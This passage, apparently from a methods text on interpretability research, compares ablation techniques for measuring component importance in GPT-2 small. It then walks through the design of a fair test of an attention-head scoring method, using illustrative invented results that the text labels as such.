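Ahmad and colleagues use a scale that shows how arbitrary an activation of zero can be. On this scale, +1 is a neuron's normal activation, −1 is its activation on the matching statement with the opposite answer, and 0 is the midpoint. Suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on the false one. An activation of zero is then at −2 on the scale, twice as far from the midpoint as the false statement's activation. If the two activations are 6 and 5, it is at −11. "Removing" the neuron by setting its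 activation to zero is therefore a strong push towards "false" in the first case and a much stronger one in the second.

Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the component with whatever constant does the least harm:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average of L(M(x with the component set to a), M(x))

M(x) is the model's normal output, and L measures how far the altered output is from it. A constant carries no information about the input, so replacing the component with a* deletes as much information as replacing it with zero or the mean. Any extra damage from using zero or the mean must come from spoofing. There is no formula for a*, so researchers search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, starts from the component's average, adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps, and checks the result on separate examples.

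Li and Janson compared the methods on the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small, using the same kind of "Mary and John" sentences. As a reference, they used counterfactual ablation, which takes each component's activation from the same sentence with different names:

| Replacement | Optimal damage as a share of this method's damage (median) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
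| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Resampled value | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zeroing came from inserting the zero value rather than from losing the component's information. Rank correlations matter more for testing scores, because overstating every component's importance by the same factor would not change the ranking. Zeroing changed the ranking considerably. Counterfactual ablation is also an imperfect measure of importance, but it disturbs the network less, and agreement with it is a reasonable sign of quality.

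The top of a ranking can be more stable than the rest. On a test of factual recall in GPT-2 small, *Beyond Importance* (2026) found that the first MLP block ranked as most important under zeroing, averaging and swapping, although the effect sizes differed. Milder methods can make differences between components harder to detect. In preliminary experiments for *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads.

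Spoofing that is unrelated to the score adds noise and makes the score look worse, but spoofing makes the score look better if readable components happen to have large constant outputs, as may have been the case in CLIP. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) shows that unnatural activations can also set off normally inactive circuits, which may seem to confirm a wrong explanation. The danger probably grows with the size of the change, since *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that the effects of swapping activations include interactions that increase with the distance between the old and new values.

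Optimal ablation does not correct for self-repair. If a component has a perfect backup, replacing the component's output with the best constant leaves the model's output unchanged, so the measured importance is zero.

### A fair test, worked through

Suppose a researcher has a new interpretability score for attention heads and wants to know whether it predicts importance in GPT-2 small. The following design avoids most of these faults:

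1. Score all 144 heads before removing any of them. Repeat the scoring with different example texts to measure how reliable the scores are.
2. Fix the sets to remove. In each layer, take the three heads with the highest scores and pair each with a low-scoring head whose output varies by a similar amount. This gives two sets of 36 heads, matched in number, layer and activity.
3. Choose a task that the model does fairly well but not perfectly, and measure the log-probability of the right answer on texts that played no part in the scoring. Add a second task if the claim is that the heads matter for the first one in particular.
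4. Remove each of the 144 heads singly, before the output projection. Use optimal constants fitted on separate texts, then check the ranking with resampled values.
5. Remove the matched sets in growing groups, first within layers and then across them. Stop before the model is reduced to guessing, since further removals would then show nothing.
6. Compute the rank correlation between score and effect over all 12 heads in each layer, and average the 12 results. Repeat the calculation after adjusting for how much each head's output varies.

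The last step uses every head, compares heads only within layers, and has a known margin of error. If score and importance are unrelated, the rank correlation among the 12 heads in a layer has a standard deviation of 1/√11 ≈ 0.30. Averaging over 12 independent layers reduces this to 0.30/√12 ≈ 0.09, so chance alone would rarely produce an average above about 0.17.

An informative score could still fail this test if it is noisy. Noise as large as van der Ben and colleagues found in detection scores would shrink a true correlation of 0.5 to about 0.21, just above that threshold. The researcher should therefore average the scores over several sets of example texts before concluding that they are uninformative.

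The group removals in step 5 guard against redundancy. Here are some invented results for the two sets of 36:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single effects | Effect of removing them together |
|---|---|---|
| High-scoring | 0.6 nats | 1.8 nats |
| Matched low-scoring | 0.6 nats | 0.7 nats |

The joint removals show that the high-scoring heads matter more as a group and that they were compensating for one another, which is why the single removals made the score look worthless. If their backups were outside the set, even the joint removal would miss their importance. The researcher would then have to remeasure the remaining heads with the high-scoring ones removed, as Gong and colleagues did for the name movers, and look for heads whose effects have grown.
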